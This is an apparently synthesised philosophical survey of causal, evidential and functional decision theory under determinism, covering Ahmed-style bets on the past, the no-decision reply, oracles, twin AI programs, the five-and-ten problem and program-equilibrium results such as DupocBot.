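Whether the shift between cases is principled depends on what makes a question count. McNamara considers the question of whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right. Holding the answer fixed would favour taking one box. He excludes this question because whether the predictor is right is not causally independent of the agent's act, and because the question supports backtracking counterfactuals. The second reason is hard to maintain, since holding L fixed in Suzie's bet also makes the past vary with her act. The first reason is better, but a determinist can get around it by asking whether the forecast *fits*, meaning that the predictor forecast the act that the past and L entail.

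| | L true, forecast fits | L true, forecast doesn't fit | L false, million there | L false, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Every column concerns only the past and the laws, which are as independent of her act as P and L are in Suzie's bet. Each column leaves both acts open and settles how much each would pay. If this question counts, it conflicts with the question about the million, because "L is true, the forecast fits and the million is there" rules out taking both boxes. That leaves only the single large cell, and she should take one box.

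McNamara could reply that people who face Newcomb's problem don't have this question in mind, whereas the definition of P draws Suzie's attention to the laws. That is probably true, but the advice would then depend on what an agent happens to notice. Two determinists with the same beliefs and desires could face the same boxes, and on this view one of them should leave $1,000 behind because she has thought of another way to draw the table. Likewise, until someone shows Suzie the second table, she should raise her hand and lose a dollar.

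## Whether a bet on one's own predetermined act is a decision

McNamara, like the others who have proposed repairs, assumes that Suzie has a choice to make when Billy offers her the bet on P. Some causal decision theorists deny this. If she isn't making a decision, there is nothing she ought to do, so their theory can't be wrong about what she ought to do.

Jeffrey, an evidential theorist, made the same move in his later work when he argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions. As Joyce (2007) explains in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Jeffrey thought that people who face these problems can't regard their choices as causes of outcomes, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce rejects this argument because he thinks deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and can thereby create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between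 those acts and the state of the world. A causal decision theorist who wants to deny that Suzie's bet is a decision therefore needs a reason that doesn't also rule out Newcomb's problem, the main case for the causal theory.

### Acts that cannot both be open

Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) concerns predictors that are incapable of error, a stronger condition than never making one. Sobel argues that an agent who sees herself as free in Newcomb's problem must treat a false forecast as possible. But if she knows the predictor can't err, she believes a false forecast is impossible. So she can't consistently think both acts are open. She must think only one is, although she can't be sure which until she is sure what she will do.

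The argument applies to Suzie if we replace the forecast with P. She knows that P, whether true or false, leaves her only one act. By Sobel's reasoning, she can't consistently regard both acts as open, so she isn't deciding between them.

Sandgren and Williamson object that Sobel's argument applies to everything else a determinist does. For a determinist deciding whether to have more toast, yesterday's state of the world is like an infallible predictor of what she will do. If the argument is sound, she isn't really making a decision about the toast either, and nobody who is certain of determinism ever makes a decision.

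*Incompatibilists* think that determinism would rule out free choice. But causal decision theorists who rely on this view face a serious problem, because they would then have no advice for a convinced determinist about anything. *Compatibilists* think that people can choose freely even if determinism is true, and they can reject Sobel's argument by distinguishing two senses of "open". The past and the laws permit only one of Suzie's acts, but both raising and lowering her hand are open in the sense that she would do either if she decided to. In his book, Ahmed stipulates that the agent is highly confident that her choice is both free and determined, which a compatibilist has no reason to find incoherent.

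### States that entail a single act

In his 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce gives a version of the reply that is meant not to affect ordinary decisions. Much like Sobel, he starts by saying that whatever the agent does, she could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. But he says the fault lies in how the problem is framed. If each state in a decision table entails a single act, then an agent who deliberates with that table is, in a phrase that Sandgren and Williamson quote, "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". She is finding out which column she is in, and so what she will do.

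Everyday choices still count as decisions because an agent can frame them using states that don't settle what she does. If only the weather matters to her when she decides whether to take an umbrella, she can use the columns "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open. Suzie's winnings depend on P, so her table has to include P, which settles what she does. McNamara reports that Joyce has stressed in conversation that the problem is limited in this way. Joyce thinks that an agent can be certain of determinism and still see herself as free, and that the trouble arises only in certain decision problems.

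On this view, whether an agent is making a decision depends on what she cares about, which Sandgren and Williamson find hard to accept. Suppose Suzie is wondering whether to raise her hand to hail a taxi. She is certain of determinism but has no stake in P, so Joyce agrees that she is making a decision. Then Billy offers her the bet. She still doesn't know what the past determines, and her act will still result from her deliberation, but now she is supposedly only finding out what she will do. Compatibilists don't let people excuse an ordinary choice by saying that the universe made it and they only discovered the result. Sandgren and Williamson see no reason to accept that excuse when the agent has a stake in P.

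Joyce's defenders can point to a real difference between the two situations. If Suzie learned which column she was in, she would still have to choose in the taxi case but would have nothing left to settle in the bet. However, she has to act before she learns which column she is in.

The reply also leaves causal decision theorists with no advice to give in cases where the right choice is obvious. McNamara's bet pays a dollar to anyone who accepts it and nothing to anyone who declines, and he compares accepting it to taking free money. If choosing whether to accept isn't a decision, a person who turns the dollar down has made no mistake.

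### Barbara and Ian

Sandgren and Williamson strengthen this objection with a case in which two people are both certain of determinism and face the same payoffs, but need different advice. The past and the laws determine that the hand is lowered in state P and raised in states Q and R.

| | P: lowers | Q: raises | R: raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | $0 (excluded) | −$100 | $200 |
| Lower the hand | $100 | $0 (excluded) | $0 (excluded) |

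Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. Sandgren and Williamson say that Barbara should lower her hand and Ian should raise his. According to the no-decision reply, neither of them is deciding, because each state entails a single act. On that view, a decision theorist can only tell them both to do as they like. Barbara and Ian could fairly complain that this advice ignores their disagreement about the world.

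In the example, Barbara is practically certain that she will raise her hand, so she hardly expects to follow the advice to lower it. To remove this oddity, suppose instead that Barbara and Ian each give P a credence of 0.5, and that Barbara gives the other 0.5 to Q while Ian gives it to R. Each is then undecided about what to do, and the values are as follows.

| | Barbara: raise | Barbara: lower | Ian: raise | Ian: lower |
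|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal | −50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Evidential and selective | −100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

All three theories recommend that Barbara lower her hand and that Ian raise his. Causal decision theorists adopted the no-decision reply to avoid giving bad advice, but in these cases it makes them withhold advice that nobody disputes.

The reply has a different problem with Partial Determination. Each state in that case rules out one of three acts and leaves two open, so even Sobel and Joyce should count it as a decision. But the ordinary causal calculation recommends the act whose only prize the laws make impossible to win. A defender could say that the agent really faces a choice between two acts but doesn't yet know which two. This doesn't help her, because she needs to know which outcomes to leave out before she chooses.

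These cases support what Ahmed calls *soft determinism*, the view that determinism is true and that decision theory should still prescribe choices for rational agents. Joyce could accept this for decisions about umbrellas and toast, but he would have to reject it for Barbara and Ian, even though they want advice for the same reason as anyone else.

Sandgren and Williamson agree with Joyce that the choice of states matters, but they think it affects which outcomes the agent should count, not whether she has a decision to make.

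### When determinism is only probable

Commentators describe Joyce's position differently. As Elga notes, Joyce denies that these cases are genuine *Newcomb problems*, to which a causal dominance argument would apply. This is subtler than flatly denying that they are decisions. Kment reconstructs an argument of Joyce's that ends with the advice to raise the hand.

In this version, the agent is highly confident of a deterministic law L but not certain of it. P is a proposition about yesterday. L and P together rule out her raising her hand, and L and not-P together rule out her lowering it. If L is false, both acts are open.

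| | L and P | L, not P | P, not L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | Excluded | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower | $1 | Excluded | $1 | −$10 |

According to Joyce, if L is true, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should deliberate as though L were false. Suppose P has a probability of 0.5 if L is false. Then raising her hand is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and lowering it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. These values stay the same even if she is 99% confident of L. She therefore raises her hand, even though, given that she raises it, she is at least 99% confident that she will lose a dollar.

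Kment doubts the first step, because facts outside an agent's influence might determine her act *by* determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also finds it unclear how the argument extends to someone who is certain of determinism, since she would have no possibilities left to deliberate about.

In his counterexample, betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. The agent has a very high credence in determinism, say 0.99, and neither act gives her evidence about it. Betting on determinism then has an expected value of $990,000, and betting on indeterminism has an expected value of about −$990,000. But if she ignores every possibility in which determinism is true, she compares $0 with $1 and bets on indeterminism. Even if determinism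 would mean that she isn't really choosing, she has good reason to care what happens to her if it is true.

### Choosing with foreknowledge

An agent might also learn what she is going to do from a source other than the laws. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, discusses agents who know something about the future because the events themselves cause their belief. He imagines an oracle telling them what will happen. Lewis thought such cases much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for causal decision theory.

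In Gallow's simplest case, an agent may take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will take the $1. She should still take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither her desires nor her beliefs about what each choice would get her. Gallow argues that if she takes the $1, she can't excuse it as inevitable, because knowing that she would take it didn't make it inevitable. If she had taken the $100, the oracle would have either said something else or been wrong, and either way she would not have known that she would take the $1. He adds that knowing you will sleep through an important meeting likewise doesn't make it reasonable to stay in bed.

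So a person can make a decision, even a bad one, when she already knows what she will choose. Suzie doesn't know which act the past determines, so it is easier to regard her as deciding. Joyce could answer that his argument is about what a state *entails*. P and the laws together leave only one act possible, whereas an oracle who might be mistaken leaves both possible.

Other cases involve foreknowledge of an outcome. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins the agent $100 if it lands heads and loses her $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle says it will land tails. If she uses the coin's chances, betting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, so causal decision theory seems to recommend a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow blames the use of chances. The agent's bet doesn't influence how the coin lands, so the coin would still land tails if she bet, and betting is worth −$50.

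It is harder to say what a pauper should do on the eve of a battle. She could spend her life savings on armour, which would raise her chance of surviving from 10% to 90%, and the oracle has told her that she will survive. Gallow values survival at 10 and her savings at 1. It is tempting to tell her to keep the money because she will survive anyway. But if she is in fact going to buy the armour, it may be what saves her. With b as her credence that she will buy it, the values are

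U(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

U(don't buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

In each line, the first term covers the cases in which she buys the armour. The 2 is what she could expect if she went without it in those cases, when her chance of surviving would be only 10%. Buying is better if b is above 0.2, and keeping the money is better if b is below that. Gallow thinks it is a fault in causal decision theory that its advice depends on what she expects to do, but he points out that this already happens in "Death in Damascus", without an oracle.

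Sandgren and Williamson suggest, without endorsing it, that the selective theory might be extended so that an agent also disregards outcomes that an oracle has ruled out. If the pauper disregarded her own death, buying the armour would be worth 10 and not buying it 11, so she would never buy it. Gallow's analysis gives a reason to resist this extension. What the oracle foresees may depend on what the pauper does, whereas a causal decision theorist who holds the past fixed thinks that P does not depend on what Suzie does.

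Gallow's closest parallel to Suzie's bet involves two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and the oracle says that the one you choose will contain the toy. If she is right and you put the sticker on your own present, you will get the toy. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a decision theory on which you should put it there. Gallow disagrees, because your choice affects what you have reason to believe about where the toy is, but can't change what is already inside the presents.

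This is the standard causal answer to Newcomb's problem, and a causal decision theorist can give the same answer about Suzie. Gallow's cases therefore give more support to the consistency of the causal position than to the no-decision reply. They won't persuade anyone who finds the answer wrong in all three cases.

### Schwarz's silence

Schwarz prefers a form of the no-decision reply that doesn't depend on freedom. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he is tempted to say that there is no fact of the matter about what an agent should do in the bet on the past or in Alice's case. Joyce, and Williamson and Sandgren in their argument from act-state independence, start from a theory with a table of states and ask whether the states are suitable. Schwarz prefers a theory in which the agent supposes each act and considers how things would then be. He thinks this kind of supposition may be undefined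 for the propositions in these cases. There may be no answer to whether L would still be true if Alice denied it, and then denying L has no value that she could compare with the value of endorsing it. Ahmed pointed out that some prominent versions of causal decision theory, including Skyrms's, already give no recommendation in her case.

On this view, Alice can be as free as anyone else, and the toast and umbrella cases pose no problem. The view also avoids Elga's proof, which assumes that supposing an act always gives a probability to H and to D.

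If there is no fact about what Alice should do, she makes no mistake by denying L, a law that she is 99% sure is true. This is a drawback for Schwarz, who shares the judgement that she should endorse L. Williamson and Sandgren face the same difficulty about the bet on plain L, and they ask whether it is a fault for a theory to give no verdict. They can reply that people confuse L with L@, but Schwarz would need his own explanation of the judgement.

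Schwarz's account might also fail to give a verdict on ordinary decisions. Frank has staked his career on a law, so he cares whether it is true even when he is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If supposing that he takes the umbrella leaves the truth of the law undefined, the value of taking the umbrella may be undefined too. Schwarz would then need a rule that lets Frank ignore his career when making this decision.

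### Accepting the loss

Some causal decision theorists, whom Sandgren and Williamson call "die-hard" causalists, accept that Suzie is making a decision, that she should raise her hand, and that she will lose a dollar by doing so. They can defend this as they defend leaving Newcomb's problem with only $1,000, by saying that the alternative would have been worse. If Suzie had lowered her hand, she would have lost $10.

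Sandgren and Williamson make two objections to the die-hards, using the case of Simone, who can win a car only if a law fails. The first is that few people share the die-hards' judgement about her, and a theory that fits more of our considered judgements is preferable, other things being equal. The second is that her bet would be wishful. The die-hards can reply that she bets because H is very probably true and her bet can't make it false, not because she is trying to break a law. Sandgren and Williamson accept that if the die-hards are right, causal decision theory needs no repair to deal with determinism.

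But the die-hards' advice to Simone changes as she follows it. As she becomes more inclined to bet, she becomes less confident of H, because H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Betting is worth 10,000h − 10(1 − h), where h is her credence in H, and its value falls to zero when h is 1/1,001. She is then about 99.9% sure that she will bet and lose $10. Under Joyce's rules of deliberation, she ends up indifferent between betting and refusing. Sandgren and Williamson think that even indifference is a mistake, because under the laws she can only lose the bet.

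McNamara's bet has the opposite pattern, because the theory recommends whichever act the agent expects to perform. If one person expects to accept the bet and does, and another expects to decline and does, a die-hard must approve of both, even though they have the same options and desires and only one leaves with a dollar.

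## Agents that know their own program

Suzie doesn't know which act the past and the laws determine, and she has no practical way to work it out. A computer program that can read its own code might be able to work out what it will do. Researchers in *agent foundations*, who study idealised agents that are part of the environment they reason about, often use such a program as an example. Suppose the program is deterministic and outputs A on a certain input. The claim that it outputs B on that input is then false in the same way as the claim that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,000, and no change in the laws of nature would make either claim true.

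In earlier cases such as raising a hand, the laws exclude the act only in combination with a particular past, whereas "this program outputs B" is impossible on its own. A machine running the program could still display B if its hardware failed, but it would no longer be computing the program correctly.

### Two copies of one program

Joe Carlsmith's main example in *Can you control the past?* is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, put the two copies far apart and give them identical inputs. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 ("cooperate") or take $1,000 for itself ("defect").

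| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the forecast. If p is the agent's credence that its twin will cooperate, cooperating has a causal value of 1,000,000p and defecting is again worth 1,000 more, so a causal reasoner defects. Its calculation gives weight to the two cells in which the moves differ, although identical programs with identical inputs can't give different outputs. An evidential reasoner gives those cells no credence, so it values cooperating at 1,000,000 and defecting at 1,000.

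Carlsmith thinks defecting here is crazy. If the agent wants certain words to appear on its twin's whiteboard, it can write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail. He also objects that, with p at 0.01, the causal value of cooperating is only $10,000, even though an agent that cooperates is certain to receive $1,000,000. He connects the case to determinism by supposing that the copying happened on Monday and the choice comes on Friday. What Monday's program would do with Friday's inputs was already settled on Monday. He argues that if the agent is still free on Friday, it in some sense chooses what Monday's program leads to. He cites Ahmed's bet on the past as a simpler case of the same kind.

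Causal decision theorists reply that the twin's move is not an effect of the agent's, and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* defends two-boxing in the same way even when both boxes are transparent, though it grants that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million. A causal decision theorist can also accept everything Carlsmith says about the whiteboards and deny only that it amounts to control.

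Carlsmith says that only the two matching outcomes are available. But if the program defects, mutual cooperation contradicts its code, as a mismatch does, so three of the four outcomes are impossible. The evidential reasoner can compare the two matching outcomes only because it hasn't worked out what its program does. Standard probability theory can't easily represent this ignorance, since it gives every logical truth a credence of 1.

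The timing of the choice also matters to a causal reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that can rewrite its own code before it is copied. It makes itself cooperate, because the change causes both copies to cooperate. If it is offered the same rewrite after the copying, it refuses, because the change would affect only one copy. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a defect in causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can answer that the two rewrites have different effects, so it is consistent to want only the first.

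### Changing the act or changing the function

Causal counterfactuals, as Yudkowsky describes them, change only the physical act. In the twins case, they change what one machine does but not what the other does. This contradicts the assumption that both machines run the same program correctly, but it is consistent if the first machine departs from its program, as it would in a hardware failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the causal method to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. In functional decision theory, an agent instead imagines a different output for its *decision function*, the mathematical function that maps its beliefs, goals and observations to an act. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on it. When imagining a different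 output, the agent changes everything that depends on its decision function and holds the rest fixed.

In the twin case, both machines compute the agent's decision function, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses an accurate model of that function. With 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values that evidential decision theory gives. In the smoking case, the gene that causes cancer doesn't compute anyone's decision function, so the agent holds the risk of cancer fixed and smokes. The agent also refuses to pay a blackmailer who exploits evidential reasoners by sending a letter about a possible scandal, since paying would not change whether the scandal exists.

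Yudkowsky and Soares also use a deterministic version of "Death in Damascus" to argue that the causal method is costly. Death has worked out from a past state of the world where the traveller will be tomorrow. She values survival at 1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1,000. Let q be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Then

U(stay) = 1,000,000(1 − q)

U(flee) = 1,000,000q − 1,000

Under Joyce's rules of deliberation, she settles where the two acts have equal value, at q = 0.5005, and each then seems to be worth 499,500. Suppose someone offers to sell her, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50% chance of surviving, and her expected value is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500. She declines because the coin seems to add nothing, even though she is certain that she will die without it. A functional reasoner values staying at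 0, fleeing at −1,000 and the coin at 499,499 after paying for it, so she buys it. Causal decision theorists can't defend the refusal by appeal to dominance, as they do with the twins, because no option here is best regardless of where Death is.

### The price in logic

Functional decision theory avoids separating the act from the program, but it has to suppose something mathematically false. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that if f is the agent's decision function, x is its situation and f(x) is in fact b, then to evaluate another act, c, the agent must ask what would happen if f(x) were c. A follower of Lewis who imagines a small miracle is describing a world with slightly different laws, but f(x) is not c in any world, whatever its laws.

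Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Soares and Levinstein (2017) add in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of the theory would need a measure of how similar two algorithms are.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why it doesn't help the agent to ask what would happen if it used a *different* function, even though this supposition involves no contradiction. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function that the agent actually uses. For the forecast to match the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though that function behaved like the other one, which is the impossible supposition again.

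The blog post *Decision theory* considers a change to the agent's physical circuitry, which it calls the agent's "innards". This supposition is consistent, because different circuitry would compute something else. The supposition supports one-boxing if the predictor made its forecast by scanning the circuitry. But one twin's circuitry has no effect on the other's, so an agent that reasons this way still defects against its twin.

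Yudkowsky and Soares regard the remaining difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. The comparison is limited because an agent that has proved what it will output knows which suppositions about its output are contradictory, while a mathematician working on an unsettled conjecture doesn't know which side is.

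The formal version of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory needs an operator that revises the agent's beliefs as if a given mathematical claim were true, and they don't know how to define one. They instead assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its decision function, and they use Pearl's method of intervening on a variable. They say that deriving such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Their values of 990,000 and 11,000 in Newcomb's problem therefore depend on a graph they drew by hand.

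A similar graph could handle Ahmed's cases well. Whether the world's state in 10 million BC leads, under our laws, to a lowered hand is a mathematical question, and answering it involves working out what Suzie's decision function does, so the graph could let P depend on that function. Supposing that the function outputs "lower" would then make P true, and Suzie would lower her hand and win her dollar. Alice would endorse L, because L doesn't depend on her function. The past and the laws could stay the same, and only the mathematical facts about where they lead would have to be different. But this graph assumes that P depends on the function, and a defender of the causal theory will ask why P should vary when everything physical that it describes stays the same.

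### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how an agent can go wrong even when choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill if it uses no special counterfactuals and only proves what follows from each of its possible outputs.

The example has two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The *universe* outputs 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The *agent* searches at length for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I output 5, the universe outputs x, and if I output 10, the universe outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

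It looks as though the agent will find no such proof and will take the $10. The argument that it takes the $5 relies on Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Writing □S for "S is provable", the theorem is

□(□S → S) → □S.

Let S be the sentence "If the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs 5 ..."

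1. Suppose that S is provable. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof with x greater than y, and outputs 5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't output 10. In formal logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true whatever its second part is. So the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can itself carry out this reasoning, since it uses only the code of the two programs.
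5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's reasoning is logically valid. S is true because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it can prove S. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and thinking longer doesn't correct it. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I output 10, I get nothing" as a reason against outputting 10, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't output 10. An agent that conditions on its acts instead gets no answer for an act it is certain it won't take, because it would have to divide by zero. The agent that relies on proof gets a definite answer, but that answer leads it to the worse choice.

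Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. If it instead looked for any proof about what its outputs lead to and then took the better option, its choice would depend on which proof it found first.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a search order that avoids the trap. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an act that provably leads to each one. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with getting $10. It can't find a proof that outputting 5 leads to $10, because if it did, it would output 5 and get $5, and its proof system would have proved something false. It can prove from the universe's code that outputting 10 leads to $10, so it takes the $10.

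That method works when the agent evaluates its own options, but it can fail when the agent evaluates another program's options. Suppose that a program always outputs "Low", and that "High", "Med" and "Low" would lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Since one can prove that the program never outputs "Med", one can also prove that if the program outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. The method may therefore identify "Med" as the program's best option. The method also requires determining which proofs exist, which no computer can do in general, and it doesn't cover environments that involve chance.

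### What logical counterfactuals would require

A theory of *logical counterfactuals* would specify what would be so if a mathematically false claim were true. In the five-and-ten problem, it would have to count "if the agent output 10, it would get $10" as true and "if the agent output 10, it would get nothing" as false, even after the agent has proved that it outputs 5. Formal logic counts both as true, so the theory can't rely on logical entailment alone to distinguish them.

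It would also have to say how far a supposed change spreads. If a program output something different, so would an exact copy, but the copy may be in another programming language or disguised in some other way. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 3 and cooperating alone 0. If the opponent's move varies with the agent's, then

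U(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

U(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate. The calculation is easy because the description of the opponent mentions the agent. It is much harder to say what happens to an algorithm that never refers to the agent's algorithm but tends to give similar answers, or to one that relies on a rough model of the agent.

When two programs reason about each other, the theory must also specify which output stays fixed while the other varies. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human, who knows that the agent is a good predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 while the human gets $9, because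 the agent is the better predictor.

Finally, the theory would have to specify which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a program outputs something other than what it actually outputs, and what stops the failure from spreading to everything else. The impossible worlds that Williamson and Sandgren use for Alice's choice are a starting point, but they prefer worlds with fewer impossible events, which seems to favour changing one twin's output over changing both. The twins would then defect. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that these questions have answers or are even meaningful.

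### Proofs about other programs

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle created by Löb's theorem. Such a logic might block step 5 of the five-and-ten argument. But if it treats "if" in the usual way, a conditional with a false first part would still be true, so the agent would need some other way to judge the option it rejects.

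*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents computer-checked proofs about programs that read each other's code. One of these programs is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In a prisoner's dilemma, it searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

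When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, the situation seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two copies cooperate if the length limit is large enough. If there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, they find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that there is such a proof. This self-fulfilling reasoning resembles the five-and-ten argument, which cost Demski and Garrabrant's agent $5, but here it gives both programs the better outcome.

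Duclaux and colleagues checked this theory in the proof-checking language Lean and settled an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets a related program, CupodBot. Their results show that exact copies can cooperate without either one evaluating what would happen if its output were different. DupocBot instead follows a fixed rule about what it can prove.

The comparison takes place outside the programs, when a player decides which one to submit, and submitting a different program is a consistent alternative. Two copies of DupocBot are in equilibrium because if one player submitted a program that defects instead, the other player's DupocBot would defect too. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, since the program a player submits affects what the opposing program reads and therefore what it does. In Carlsmith's case, by contrast, the copies are already running and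 neither can read the other's code, so a causal reasoner still defects.
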